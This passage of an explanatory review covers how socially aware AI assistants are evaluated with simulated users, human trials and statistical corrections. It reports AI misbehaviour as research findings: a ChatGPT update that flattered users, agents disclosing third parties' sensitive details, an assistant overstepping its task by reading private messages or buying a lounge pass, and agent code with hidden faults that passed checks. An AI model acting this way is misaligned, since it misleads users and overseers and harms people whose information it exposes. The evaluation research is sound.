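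Peng and colleagues explain how a twin can get better at ranking people without getting more accurate. Suppose two people of similar background rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics may predict 3 for both, while a model given their full records may predict 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point on average, but only the second correctly predicts which person feels less in control.

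These results look much worse than those of Park and colleagues, partly because the tasks differ. Park and colleagues predicted survey answers from interviews and other survey answers on broadly similar subjects, while many of the 19 new studies were further from anything in the twins' records. The newer model may also have helped. In Park and colleagues' later analysis, twins with an interview and survey matched their own person 73 per cent of the time and a simulation with no personal information 64 per cent of the time. Peng and colleagues had found that twins were instead closer to the generic model than to the people they represented.

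The correlations in the two lines of work also measure different things. Peng and colleagues note that the much higher correlation in the original interview study is calculated across questions for each person. Such a correlation can be high even if the model has no information about the individual, because nearly everyone rates certain things higher than others. Testing whether an assistant can tell Charlie's wishes from Dave's requires a correlation across people.

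### Why a good average can hide poor predictions

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, explain the problem with a thought experiment. If a set of twins gives answers with exactly the same distribution as those of the real people, shuffling the answers among the twins leaves the average and the spread unchanged. In an experiment with two groups, shuffling within each group also preserves the difference between them. But each twin now has another twin's answers, so the set contains no information about individuals.

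In the Twin-2K-500 data, one test measured framing, where the wording of a choice affects what people choose. The effect was 0.761 standard deviations for people and 0.941 for their simulated twins, which an experimenter would call a successful replication. But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was only 0.003. The median correlation across the twelve tasks was 0.028.

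The opposite can happen too. The task with the highest individual correlation, 0.260, had an average effect in the wrong direction. Developers can't infer one kind of accuracy from the other. A simulated society that matches a survey's totals may still be useless for testing whether an assistant adapts to its user.

Some of these correlations are low because the tasks are hard to predict from any information. If people answer a framing question almost at random, no twin can match them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many of the tasks have no obvious connection with the personal information in the records. Individual prediction can also be weak on other tasks. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), models that inferred people's personality scores from their writing often predicted scores close to those they would have predicted for anyone. This keeps the average error low,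 because most people are near the average, but it gives poor predictions for unusual people. The errors in *CIDER* show a similar pattern. Among participants who rejected the vaguest anonymous message, which most people accepted, Sonnet wrongly predicted acceptance 66 per cent of the time, even with six scenarios of history.

The people who matter most to a socially aware assistant are often unusual ones, such as the colleague who can't bear interruptions or the friend whose address must stay secret. Twins tend to make such people look more typical than they are. In 154 of Peng and colleagues' 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the real ones. The twins also rated online ad targeting as less intrusive than their human counterparts did, and hiring by algorithm as more acceptable. Testing an intrusive assistant on a society of such twins would probably make it look more welcome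 than it is, even if the twins ranked people correctly by how much they minded.

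## What are the limits of trials with real users?

Simulated users can't show how a real colleague will react to a ringing phone, so real people eventually have to try the assistant. Researchers usually arrange these trials in one of four ways.

| Kind of trial | What happens | What researchers observe | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storyboard | People look at an illustrated situation and judge what the assistant does | Opinions about an imagined event | Behaviour |
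| Wizard of Oz | People use a prototype that a hidden person controls | Reactions to an assistant that seems to work | The finished software's mistakes |
| Field deployment | People use a working assistant in their own lives for days or months | Behaviour in ordinary situations | Rare situations, and often people's reasons |
| Live comparison (A/B test) | A company gives two versions to randomly chosen users | Differences in ratings and usage | Anything the company doesn't record |

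In a storyboard study, Alice would see a drawing of a meeting and say whether the phone should ring. In a Wizard of Oz study, a researcher in the next room would decide when it rings. According to Xuan and colleagues, such studies are good at revealing broad trends in how people respond to an assistant's timing, style and independence, but they don't show how an assistant should treat a new user it knows nothing about. The hidden operator in a Wizard of Oz study also has human tact, so participants may approve of an assistant that nobody can build yet. Field deployments and live comparisons avoid this problem because they use the real software.

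### Pleasing the researcher

People who take part in a study often want it to succeed. *Yours is Better!* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) measured how this affects their answers by showing 200 men in Bangalore the same video clip on two identical phones. The interviewer mentioned that one phone used her new video player. Only 56 men correctly said the clips looked the same. Another 103 preferred the interviewer's clip and 41 preferred the other, a ratio of 2.5 to 1.

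Auto rickshaw drivers questioned by a foreign interviewer with a translator preferred the interviewer's clip by 35 to 7, the highest ratio. But university students, whose social status was close to the interviewers', also preferred the interviewer's clip, by 49 to 25. In a second experiment, one clip was visibly worse, with a much lower resolution and half the frame rate. When the interviewer claimed neither clip, 4 of 50 rickshaw drivers preferred the worse one, compared with 27 of 50 when the foreign interviewer said it was hers.

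These interviews lasted two or three minutes, and the bias may be weaker among people who use a product for weeks. Still, 72 per cent of the men who preferred one of two identical things chose the researcher's. In the 34-person storyboard study, participants chose the personalised messages 62 per cent of the time, but that lead is convincing only if they couldn't tell which messages were the researchers' own. A trial with a single assistant can't hide the researchers' version among alternatives, and participants usually know who built it.

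### New products and inexperienced users

Novelty has a similar effect. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) gave 48 people pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The products in each pair worked identically and differed only in details like colour and in a label that called one "old" and the other "new". Up to 77 per cent of participants preferred the "new" one. The label affected behaviour less, though people missed their targets 9.7 per cent less often with the "new" mouse. Measuring behaviour therefore reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

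Many participants have also never used an assistant like the one they are testing. In the user study for *ProAgent* (2025), 18 of the 20 participants had never used a proactive assistant. The 20 students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) had all used ChatGPT, but none had used a comparable agent that could send emails, write files and run commands by itself. Such people can report a first impression, but they can't know whether repeated interruptions will annoy them.

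A longer trial helps, but people drop out. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, added a proactive assistant to professional developers' programming software for five working days. At certain moments, it offered to improve their code, and they could look at the suggestion, dismiss the offer or ignore it. Response rates stayed stable, which the researchers take as a sign that the assistant remained useful, but the number of active users fell from 18 to 8 during the trial.

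If the developers who stopped were the least interested ones, the average should have risen as they left. For example, if ten of the 18 responded to 30 per cent of offers and the other eight to 55 per cent, the average would be 41 per cent on the first day and 55 per cent once the ten had left. A stable average could then mean that the remaining users were losing interest. But the developers who left may have stopped for unrelated reasons, such as having less code to write that week. Fifteen developers answered the final survey, probably including some who had stopped using the assistant, but the usage logs were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't match them to the answers.

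### How many people a trial needs

To compare two groups of people, researchers need roughly this many in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups' averages, in standard deviations. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. For a difference of 0.5, conventionally called medium, the formula gives 63 people per group, and a correction for small samples raises this to 64. A small difference of 0.2 requires nearly 400 per group. Groups of 12, about the size of those in Xuan and colleagues' follow-up study, can reliably detect only differences of about 1.2 standard deviations or more, and most improvements to an assistant are likely to be smaller than that.

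Researchers need far fewer people if everyone tries both versions. If the correlation between people's two ratings is 0.5, about 34 people are enough to detect a medium difference, compared with 128 when each person tries only one version. However, trying the first version influences how people rate the second.

Testing whether a rule's benefit depends on context takes many more people. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new ringer rule helps more in meetings than at home, and each person tries one rule in one place. Detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations between the two benefits takes about 500 people, because the estimate combines the random errors of four groups.

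Researchers can't stage serious harm, so they use invented data or low-stakes tasks. Participants with nothing to lose may be less careful, much as people overstate what they would pay when no money changes hands. A typical trial also involves too little use for researchers to rely on harm occurring naturally. Kuo and colleagues recorded only 229 offers from their assistant, so they would very probably have missed a harm that occurs once in 10,000 offers.

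### What an ignored suggestion means

Developers in Kuo and colleagues' study looked at 52 per cent of the suggestions offered just after they had saved a finished piece of work. They looked at only 31 per cent of those offered after they had rejected an edit by the AI, and dismissed 62 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference to timing, but the assistant also offered different things: a review of finished code in the first case, and another attempt at what the developer had just rejected in the second. To isolate timing, the assistant would have to make the same offer at randomly chosen moments.

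An ignored suggestion is harder to interpret than a dismissed one. After giving the AI an unclear request, developers ignored 31 per cent of its offers to help. In earlier interviews, seven developers indicated that they often rejected suggestions because they were switching tasks, not because they disapproved. Writers in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) ignored suggestions when they already knew what to write next.

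A suggestion can also come too early. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), which used simulated users, an assistant might offer to schedule a meeting when the user had seen only the first words of an email. The user could ignore the offer, read the email and then decide. Simulated users can't show how often real people do this. A simple count of acceptances and rejections wouldn't show whether the user disliked the suggestion or just wasn't ready for it. The assistant needs to know which, because it should change the suggestion in the first case and the timing in the second. If the user was merely distracted, it may not need to change anything.

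Researchers can ask users why they accepted, ignored or rejected help. The interviews in *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) did this, and also covered whether participants had ever declined help while unsure of themselves. In Kuo and colleagues' trial, the daily survey appeared five minutes after a developer interacted with the assistant, so it probably missed many of the ignored offers. An assistant's developer could ask users about a random sample of ignored offers, though each question would interrupt them again. The assistant could also repeat some ignored offers at random later times. If people then accept them, the original timing was probably wrong.

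### Choosing between one's own reply and an agent's

An accepted suggestion can be equally ambiguous. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) gave each of 300 American adults one of six situations, such as answering a friend who wants help with a job opportunity. Participants wrote a reply based on invented messages and notes, then read an AI agent's reply and indicated whether they preferred their own, preferred the agent's or thought both were good. The researchers had chosen situations in which the agent's reply disclosed every item the test's designers considered sensitive. In the job example, it revealed another candidate's traumatic experience.

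The survey did not mention privacy until after this choice. The researchers then pointed out each sensitive item, explained whom it concerned and who would receive it, and asked how harmful disclosing it would be. They counted a disclosure as harmful only if the participant rated the item at least "somewhat harmful".

Forty-eight per cent of participants preferred the agent's reply or thought that both it and their own draft were good. The paper reports that, if "both look good" counts as choosing the agent's reply, 181 of the chosen replies contained a harmful disclosure, compared with 71 of the participants' own drafts. On the same count, the average share of harmful items disclosed rose from 15.7 per cent in the drafts to 55.0 per cent in the chosen replies. If only a clear preference for the agent's reply counts, it rose to 38.4 per cent.

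These increases appear too large. The researchers sorted all but four participants into six groups, and their descriptions of the groups imply the totals below.

| Participants | People | Harmful drafts | Harmful chosen replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose their own reply and mentioned privacy | 85 | 14 | 14 |
| Chose their own reply for its personal voice, or fitted no group | 42 | 14 | 14–18 |
| Chose their own reply and rated nothing harmful | 22 | 0 | 0 |
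| Chose the agent's reply or both, and later rated something harmful | 64 | 14 | 64 |
| Chose the agent's reply or both, and rated nothing harmful | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Had already disclosed all the harmful items in their own draft | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Total | 300 | 71 | 121–125 |

The 58 people who rated nothing harmful can't have made a harmful disclosure under the study's definition. Including them would bring the total to between 179 and 183, so the published figure of 181 probably includes them by mistake. Without them, the average share of harmful items disclosed is about 36 per cent rather than 55. The increase is still substantial, and nearly all of it comes from the 64 people who chose the agent's reply, or liked both, and later objected to something in it.

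### Preference or oversight?

These 64 people may have missed the sensitive items, which would be a failure of oversight. Or they may have noticed them and still preferred the agent's reply, perhaps because it was more detailed, as 56 per cent of them mentioned. They may also have had no objection until the researchers pointed the items out, just as the notes in *Elessar*'s survey may have created some of the preferences they were meant to inform.

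Zhang and colleagues favour the first explanation, and it probably fits many of the 64. In their own drafts, these people had disclosed only 9.6 per cent of the items they later rated harmful, and they said they chose the reply because it was useful, without citing a trade-off with privacy. But even after the researchers had pointed out the disclosures, only about a third of them raised privacy concerns about the agent, and they remained about as comfortable delegating such tasks. Some may have thought the harm was worth it.

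Letting participants choose again after telling them what the agent's reply had disclosed would have helped to settle this. People who had missed an item should switch to a safer reply, while people who had accepted the disclosure should keep their choice. Some might switch just because a second question suggests that their first answer was wrong, so a control group could choose again after the researchers pointed out a harmless detail. Before revealing anything, the researchers could also ask participants what the reply had disclosed. If someone can't name the item, it probably wasn't the reason they chose the reply.

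A failure of oversight is easier to identify when nobody could want the result. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. In 71 tasks, the fault was hidden and the code passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed 28 of these faults and missed 43. In 34 of the 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

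In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants went beyond the required automatic check, but often only by re-running an example or asking the agent to look again. In 5 of the 35 cases where a check exposed the fault, they still failed to recognise it. A user's approval, or even a record that they inspected something, is therefore weak evidence that they understood it.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference exaggerates how much longer they spent checking. In a study by Kuo and colleagues, developers responded to code in 45 seconds when the assistant had offered help unprompted and in 101 seconds when they had asked for it. The researchers take the faster response as a sign that unprompted suggestions were easier to understand, but the task times above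 suggest that developers may also have checked them less carefully.

Inattention is a less likely explanation when the assistant names the action it wants to take. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group of 35 people first set general rules, most of which told the assistant to ask. In 56 cases, it then asked someone to approve a kind of action for which that person had earlier answered "never", and they approved 24.

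Participants may have changed their minds when they saw the details, clicked through without thinking, or not cared because nothing real was at stake. Yan acknowledges that the study can't show which. At the end, participants marked each completed action as fine, unwanted or unclear. Comparing these marks with the approvals would help, because approving an action and then calling it unwanted looks more like a lapse than a change of mind.

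*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes another useful design, for tasks on websites that try to manipulate visitors. Each participant did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent, then watched a recording of the session and explained their decisions. The tasks done alone show what people do without an agent, and the explanations may show whether they noticed what the agent did differently. But people sometimes invent reasons afterwards, so researchers shouldn't rely only on the explanations.

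### The people nobody recruits

Trials usually recruit only the person who would use the assistant. In one of Zhang and colleagues' situations, a therapist writes a Facebook post about a patient's recovery. Participants playing the therapist rated how harmful the disclosures were, but no patients did. One participant's draft named the patient and exaggerated how long the patient had been sober.

On average, participants rated disclosing details about their own finances or travel plans as more harmful than disclosing details about a patient or a forthcoming book. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people worry less about other people's information than about their own. This is plausible, but the situations also differed in audience and kind of information. Guo and colleagues assigned roles at random, which allows a fairer comparison, but participants who only imagined being the subject of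 a message had none of their own private information at risk.

Including other affected people can be difficult in practice. Bob would have to consent before he called, and would then know the phone was part of a trial. Charlie and Dave are easier to recruit, because a researcher could enrol the whole team and question everyone after each meeting. That would cost more than recruiting Alice alone, but it would record reactions that are missing from her ratings.

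Live comparisons can also mismeasure an assistant's effects on other people. Suppose a new version makes Alice's phone ring more often, which annoys Charlie. If he uses the old version, he may rate it lower because he is annoyed, making the new version look better by comparison. If he doesn't use the product at all, his annoyance may not appear in the data.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

Users in a live comparison can favour a model that flatters them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's standard test results looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly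 off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically report flattery. No test before release measured flattery directly. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

The live comparison lacked construct validity. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, usage, and the like. People can enjoy flattery, so these measures didn't capture whether the model was good for them. A larger sample would not have solved this problem. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even one in a thousand would have been 500,000 people, far more than the 64 per group needed to detect a medium difference.

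The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well in a test that counts approval, much as *Elessar* scored well on the utilities it used to make decisions. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

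The testers' doubts, though vague, were at least a reason to investigate before release, and OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over such doubts even when the live comparison looks good. But the case doesn't show that expert testers should always overrule users, because OpenAI does not report how often its testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be fine.

### What wide use adds

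Wide use revealed within days what the earlier checks had missed. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, had decided by Sunday that the model's behaviour was not good enough, and began a full withdrawal on Monday. Wide use also brings in situations that developers didn't plan for. OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its work. With enough users, even rare problems come up regularly, and some people will keep using an agent long enough for the novelty to wear off.

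Usage records rarely explain why people accept, ignore or abandon an assistant. If Alice switches off the program that controls her phone's ringer after a month, she may have found it intrusive, bought another phone or learned to manage her calls without it. The record is the same in each case. Collecting more records would only give a more precise estimate of how often people leave. To learn why, the program's maker would have to ask a random sample of those who left, and many may not reply.

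## How can simulation and evidence from people be combined?

Trials with people give trustworthy results but can cover only a few cases. A developer can run some of those cases in simulation too, measure how far off the simulated results are, and use that error to correct the simulated results for thousands of other cases. The table applies this method to the program that controls Alice's phone.

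| Step | With Alice's phone | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Seed from people | Survey phone owners, callers and colleagues, and base the simulated people on their answers | Preferences that a developer or language model made up |
| Simulate widely | Run many combinations of place, company and urgency, with several models playing the people | Failures in situations nobody could stage, and results that depend on one simulator |
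| Find the cases on which the conclusion turns | Vary the doubtful numbers and note where the best ringer setting changes | Conclusions that rest on a guess |
| Test those cases with different people | Recruit another team and observe how its members react | Simulated reactions that real people don't share |
| Correct the estimate | Adjust the simulated success rate by the average gap between people and simulation | Bias in the overall figure |
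| Watch use after release | Question a random sample of users and their colleagues | Situations missing from the test, and changes over time |

The purpose of the simulation determines who should be in it. Zhu and colleagues match the simulated users to population data when they want realistic proportions. For a stress test, they include extra simulated users who face particular difficulties.

### Correcting the simulated result

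The correction is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, designed it for problems with many cheap predictions and few expensive measurements. For an average, it works like this:

corrected estimate = F(all) + [Y(paired) − F(paired)]

F(all) is the average result over many simulated runs. Y(paired) is the average result with people on a smaller sample of tasks, and F(paired) is the average simulated result on those tasks.

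In an invented example, an assistant succeeds in 78 per cent of 2,000 simulated runs. On 200 other tasks, each run with both real and simulated users, it succeeds 62 per cent of the time with people and 76 per cent in simulation. The corrected estimate is 78 + (62 − 76) = 64 per cent. This is 2 points higher than the human results alone because the paired tasks were slightly harder in simulation than the rest.

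Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation, which they call the difference estimator. It removes bias on average whatever the quality of the simulation, but it doesn't always make the estimate more precise. The standard error is:

√[variance of (Y − F) / n + variance of F / N]

Here n is the number of paired tasks (200) and N is the number of simulated runs (2,000). The first term dominates, so precision depends mainly on whether the simulation predicts which tasks succeed with people. The table shows two ways the 200 pairs could turn out, both with the same 14-point gap.

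| | Correlation about 0.6 | Correlation about 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success with people and in simulation | 119 tasks | 103 tasks |
| Success with people only | 5 | 21 |
| Success in simulation only | 33 | 49 |
| Success in neither | 43 | 27 |
| Standard error, human results alone | 3.4 points | 3.4 points |
| Standard error, full correction | 3.1 points | 4.2 points |
| Standard error, weighted correction | 2.8 points | 3.4 points |

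With a correlation of 0.2, the two results disagree on 70 tasks, and the full correction is worse than ignoring the simulation. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when the full correction helps. With very many simulated runs, the variance of the simulated results must be less than twice their covariance with the human results. In this example, the correlation must be above 0.44, or above 0.48 once the random error in the 2,000 runs is included.

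### Giving the simulation less weight

A later version avoids most of this problem. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, start from the human results and multiply the simulated part by a weight, λ:

weighted estimate = Y(paired) + λ × [F(all) − F(paired)]

A weight of 0 ignores the simulation, and a weight of 1 gives the full correction. The best weight is the covariance of Y and F divided by the product of (1 + n/N) and the variance of F. It is about 0.6 in the first column of the table and 0.2 in the second, which gives estimates of 63.2 and 62.4 per cent.

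With the higher correlation, the 200 human results become as informative as just under 300. Unlimited simulated runs would raise this only to about 310. With a correlation of 0.2, the 200 results become as informative as about 208. Dou and colleagues reported that a tutoring conversation cost 9 cents to simulate and $5.33 with a person. At those prices, the 2,200 simulated runs would cost about $200. They would save about $500 worth of human conversations with the higher correlation and about $40 with the lower one.

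Estimating the weight from the same few human results also adds error. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved that for n normally distributed human results, weighting beats using the human results alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.07 for 200 results and 0.32 for 12. The thresholds for pass-or-fail results differ, but the same trade-off applies. Mani and colleagues also found that using the same results to choose the weight and to judge the precision tends to make the confidence interval too narrow. To avoid this, testers can split the results in half, use each half to choose the weight for the other, and average the two estimates. For 200 results, this raises the threshold to about 0.10.

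Combining simulated and human data has mostly brought small gains in practice. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were equivalent to at most 11,275 human decisions. In another study, with 100 human responses to each of two large surveys, the gain was at most 14 per cent. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reports a better result from a related method, which uses a model's predictions to help adjust for chance differences between the groups in a trial. In one setting, the gain was equivalent to adding nearly 50 per cent more participants.

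Testers can sometimes improve the correlation between simulated and human results by running each simulated task several times and averaging. If a single run has a correlation of 0.3 with the human result and 0.5 with another run of the same task, the average of five runs has a correlation of about 0.39 with the human result. Averaging reduces the randomness in the simulator, but not in what people do.

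### Difficult cases and representative samples

The developer wants people to test the cases that determine the conclusion, such as an urgent call with two colleagues in the room, but the correction needs a representative sample. If people test only difficult cases, the measured gap may be much larger than the gap in ordinary cases.

*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) describes a method that sends a case to people more often when the model is unsure about it, and still gives valid confidence intervals. Every case needs a known chance of selection above zero, because a case that can't be selected can't contribute to the correction. Selected cases must also count for more if they were less likely to be selected. If each group chat has a 40 per cent chance of selection and each one-to-one chat has a 4 per cent chance, every selected one-to-one chat counts ten times as much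 as a selected group chat.

This can backfire if the model is confident but wrong. A few cases that were unlikely to be selected then have both very large weights and large errors, and *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) found that this can make the estimates very noisy. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, address this by learning a smoother selection rule from the data. These methods have been used in areas such as opinion research and proteomics, but language models playing users may estimate their own uncertainty less accurately. A simpler option is to recruit people for two samples, a random one for the correction and a hand-picked one for the difficult cases.

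### What the correction can't repair

The paired tasks must come from the same population as the tasks being estimated. If the estimate is about real use, the simulated runs must also have a realistic mix of contexts. Song and colleagues warn that testers largely can't check this from the data and must rely on the study's design. Random selection of tasks helps, but people also choose whether to take part and whether to stay. If the people most annoyed by a ringing phone leave the trial, the measured gap will be too small. An estimate from the human results alone would also be biased.

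The simulator must also be independent of the paired results, which is one reason to test with people other than those who supplied the preferences. Otherwise the simulation will fit the people in the trial better than it fits anyone else, and the correction will be too small. User profiles written from the paired conversations, like those in *SimulatorArena*, would cause this problem.

The gap between simulated and real results is also specific to the assistant tested. A new version may ask more questions, which real users might find tedious but simulated users might answer readily, so the old 14-point correction would no longer apply. The developer needs some new human results after each major update, and a random sample of cases from real use is a good source.

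Finally, the human measure has to be valid. Suppose people rate 62 per cent of conversations as successful, but 10 per cent of all conversations got that rating only because the assistant flattered the user. The correction will still move the simulated result towards 62 per cent. Question wording can also bias the measure. If people answer "allow" and "forbid" questions differently, the correction will bring the simulation closer to the answers for whichever wording the researchers used.

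Simulation may help find bad questions before people answer them. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) has simulated participants from different demographic groups answer a draft questionnaire, then examines their written reasoning for signs that they understood a question differently. People then answer the revised version. This is a sensible use of simulation because a false alarm leads only to a little unnecessary rewriting. But a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer, and a question that causes no problems for any model may still confuse people.

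### When may simulated participants replace people?

Some researchers check that a model matches people in one setting, then use it without people in similar settings. The best evidence for this approach comes from large replications. In one cited by Hullman and colleagues, language models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects from 156 experiments in psychology and management. However, the models also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant with people. Some of those effects may be real but were missed because the original studies were too small, though this probably doesn't explain most of them.

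Even very accurate simulated answers can lead to a wrong conclusion if the errors are concentrated in one group. Hullman and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a model labelled 90 per cent of cases correctly. When researchers used its labels in a regression, the estimate was off by about 30 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time. Hullman and colleagues conclude that uncorrected simulation isn't suitable for confirming a hypothesis.

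*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) is more optimistic and gives a formula for the number of simulated participants that could replace a human sample. If simulated answers vary as much as human ones and the model reliably follows the experimental conditions, the formula reduces to:

simulated participants = human participants / (1 − bias / effect)²

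Here the effect is the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. If a study needs 64 people per group and the bias is half the size of the effect, it needs 64 / 0.25 = 256 simulated participants per group. If the bias is as large as the effect, no number is enough. But the formula assumes that bias hides part of a real effect. When bias creates a false effect, adding simulated participants only makes the false result more convincing, and the 83 per cent figure suggests that bias often creates false effects. The researchers also need human data to estimate the bias.

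A more widely accepted use is to simulate many possible studies and run only the promising ones with people. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) argues that models are ready for cautious use in exploratory work such as pilot studies, where missing an interesting possibility can be worse than a false alarm. The benefit depends on how researchers choose which studies to run. Suppose that 10 of 100 ideas for improving an assistant work, and that a model gives significant results for 81 per cent of the good ideas and 83 per cent of the bad ones. Researchers who kept every idea with a significant result would select about 8 good ideas and 75 bad ones, which is no better than picking at random. Ranking ideas by the size of the simulated effect should work better, because simulated and human effect sizes correlated at roughly 0.5 and 0.85 in two large collections of experiments.

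*What Would GPT Click* (2026) rejects synthetic participants even for practical design work, calling them "particularly untenable". It simulated twelve real studies of where people first click on a page to complete a task. The models' clicks could be misleading because the models matched words by meaning where people relied on other cues, and their comments were too positive. This is good evidence against asking models where people will click, but it doesn't show that simulated users are useless for finding software faults.

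Part of the disagreement comes from different standards of success. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), which argues that richer personas fail to reproduce individuals, sorts the literature into advocates and critics. It counts a paper as an advocate if it reports success "at any fidelity level", even if the simulation matches only averages. Such a paper and a critic who shows that the same model can't predict individuals can both be right. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that averages can match when differences between subgroups do not, and that models are worse at reproducing interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. A socially aware assistant depends on such interactions.

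Developers can reasonably rely on simulation alone when they can verify the result without trusting the simulated person. If an assistant sends Bob's medical details to Charlie, the developer can see the disclosure in the log, regardless of who played Bob, and fix the problem without recruiting anyone. Developers need evidence from people to learn whether someone in Bob's position would have minded a vaguer message, because a simulated Bob can only suggest an answer.

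Relying on simulation could also influence which questions researchers ask. Hullman and colleagues expect models to predict reactions to text better than the effects of tone or gesture. Developers might therefore test thousands of written replies and neglect facial expressions in meetings.

### What a published test should report

Researchers who publish a test should state where the simulated people's preferences came from, whether a survey, the developers, or the model itself. They should also report how many real people the preferences are based on and what questions those people answered. They can measure how much the personas contribute by running the test again without them. When Zhu and colleagues simulated specialists reviewing a patient for a clinical trial, the association between profession and priorities was 0.93 with personas and 0.06 without, on a scale from 0 to 1. The personas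 therefore produced nearly all the differences between professions, so it is especially important to know where they came from.

Testers should report results separately for each of several simulators. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that assistants trained with its simulator beat those trained with GPT-5.5 under all nine user models in its evaluation, none of which had been used in training. This is much stronger evidence than a win under one user model, although all nine are language models and may share the same unrealistic patience. Testers can also check a simulator by including systems whose ranking is known in advance, as *Sim4IA-Bench* (2025) describes for search systems. For example, they could add a version of the phone program that always rings, and distrust any simulator that does not rank it below a sensible version.

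Researchers who check simulators also need to report what their checks would miss. Zhou and colleagues deliberately mixed simulated users who favoured one assistant into otherwise sound groups. When 10 per cent of the relevant sessions were affected, their best measure scored 0.55 at telling the mixed groups from sound ones, where guessing would score 0.5. It reached 0.99 only when all of those sessions were affected.

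Reports should give the results of human checks for each group, along with the number of people in it. If simulation overstates an assistant's score by 14 points on average, the gap could be 8 points for 150 people and 32 points for the other 50. Subtracting 14 points from everyone's score would then still overstate the smaller group's score by 18 points. Reports should also separate behaviour, task success and ratings, as the study by Zhou and colleagues with 451 participants does, and list results for people who are affected by the assistant but don't use it.

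Finally, the report should say whether the ranking of assistants survives the correction. The figures below are again invented.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Success with simulated users | 78% | 74% |
| Correction from paired tasks | −14 points | −6 points |
| Corrected success rate | 64% | 68% |

Assistant A scores higher in simulation, perhaps because its developers trained it with the same simulator, but B leads by 4 points after the correction. If each corrected rate has a standard error of 3.1 points and the two are independent, that difference has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so the test no longer supports ranking A first but doesn't establish that B is better. The developers would need roughly nine times as many paired tasks and simulated runs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points, or fewer if they tested both assistants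 on the same tasks.
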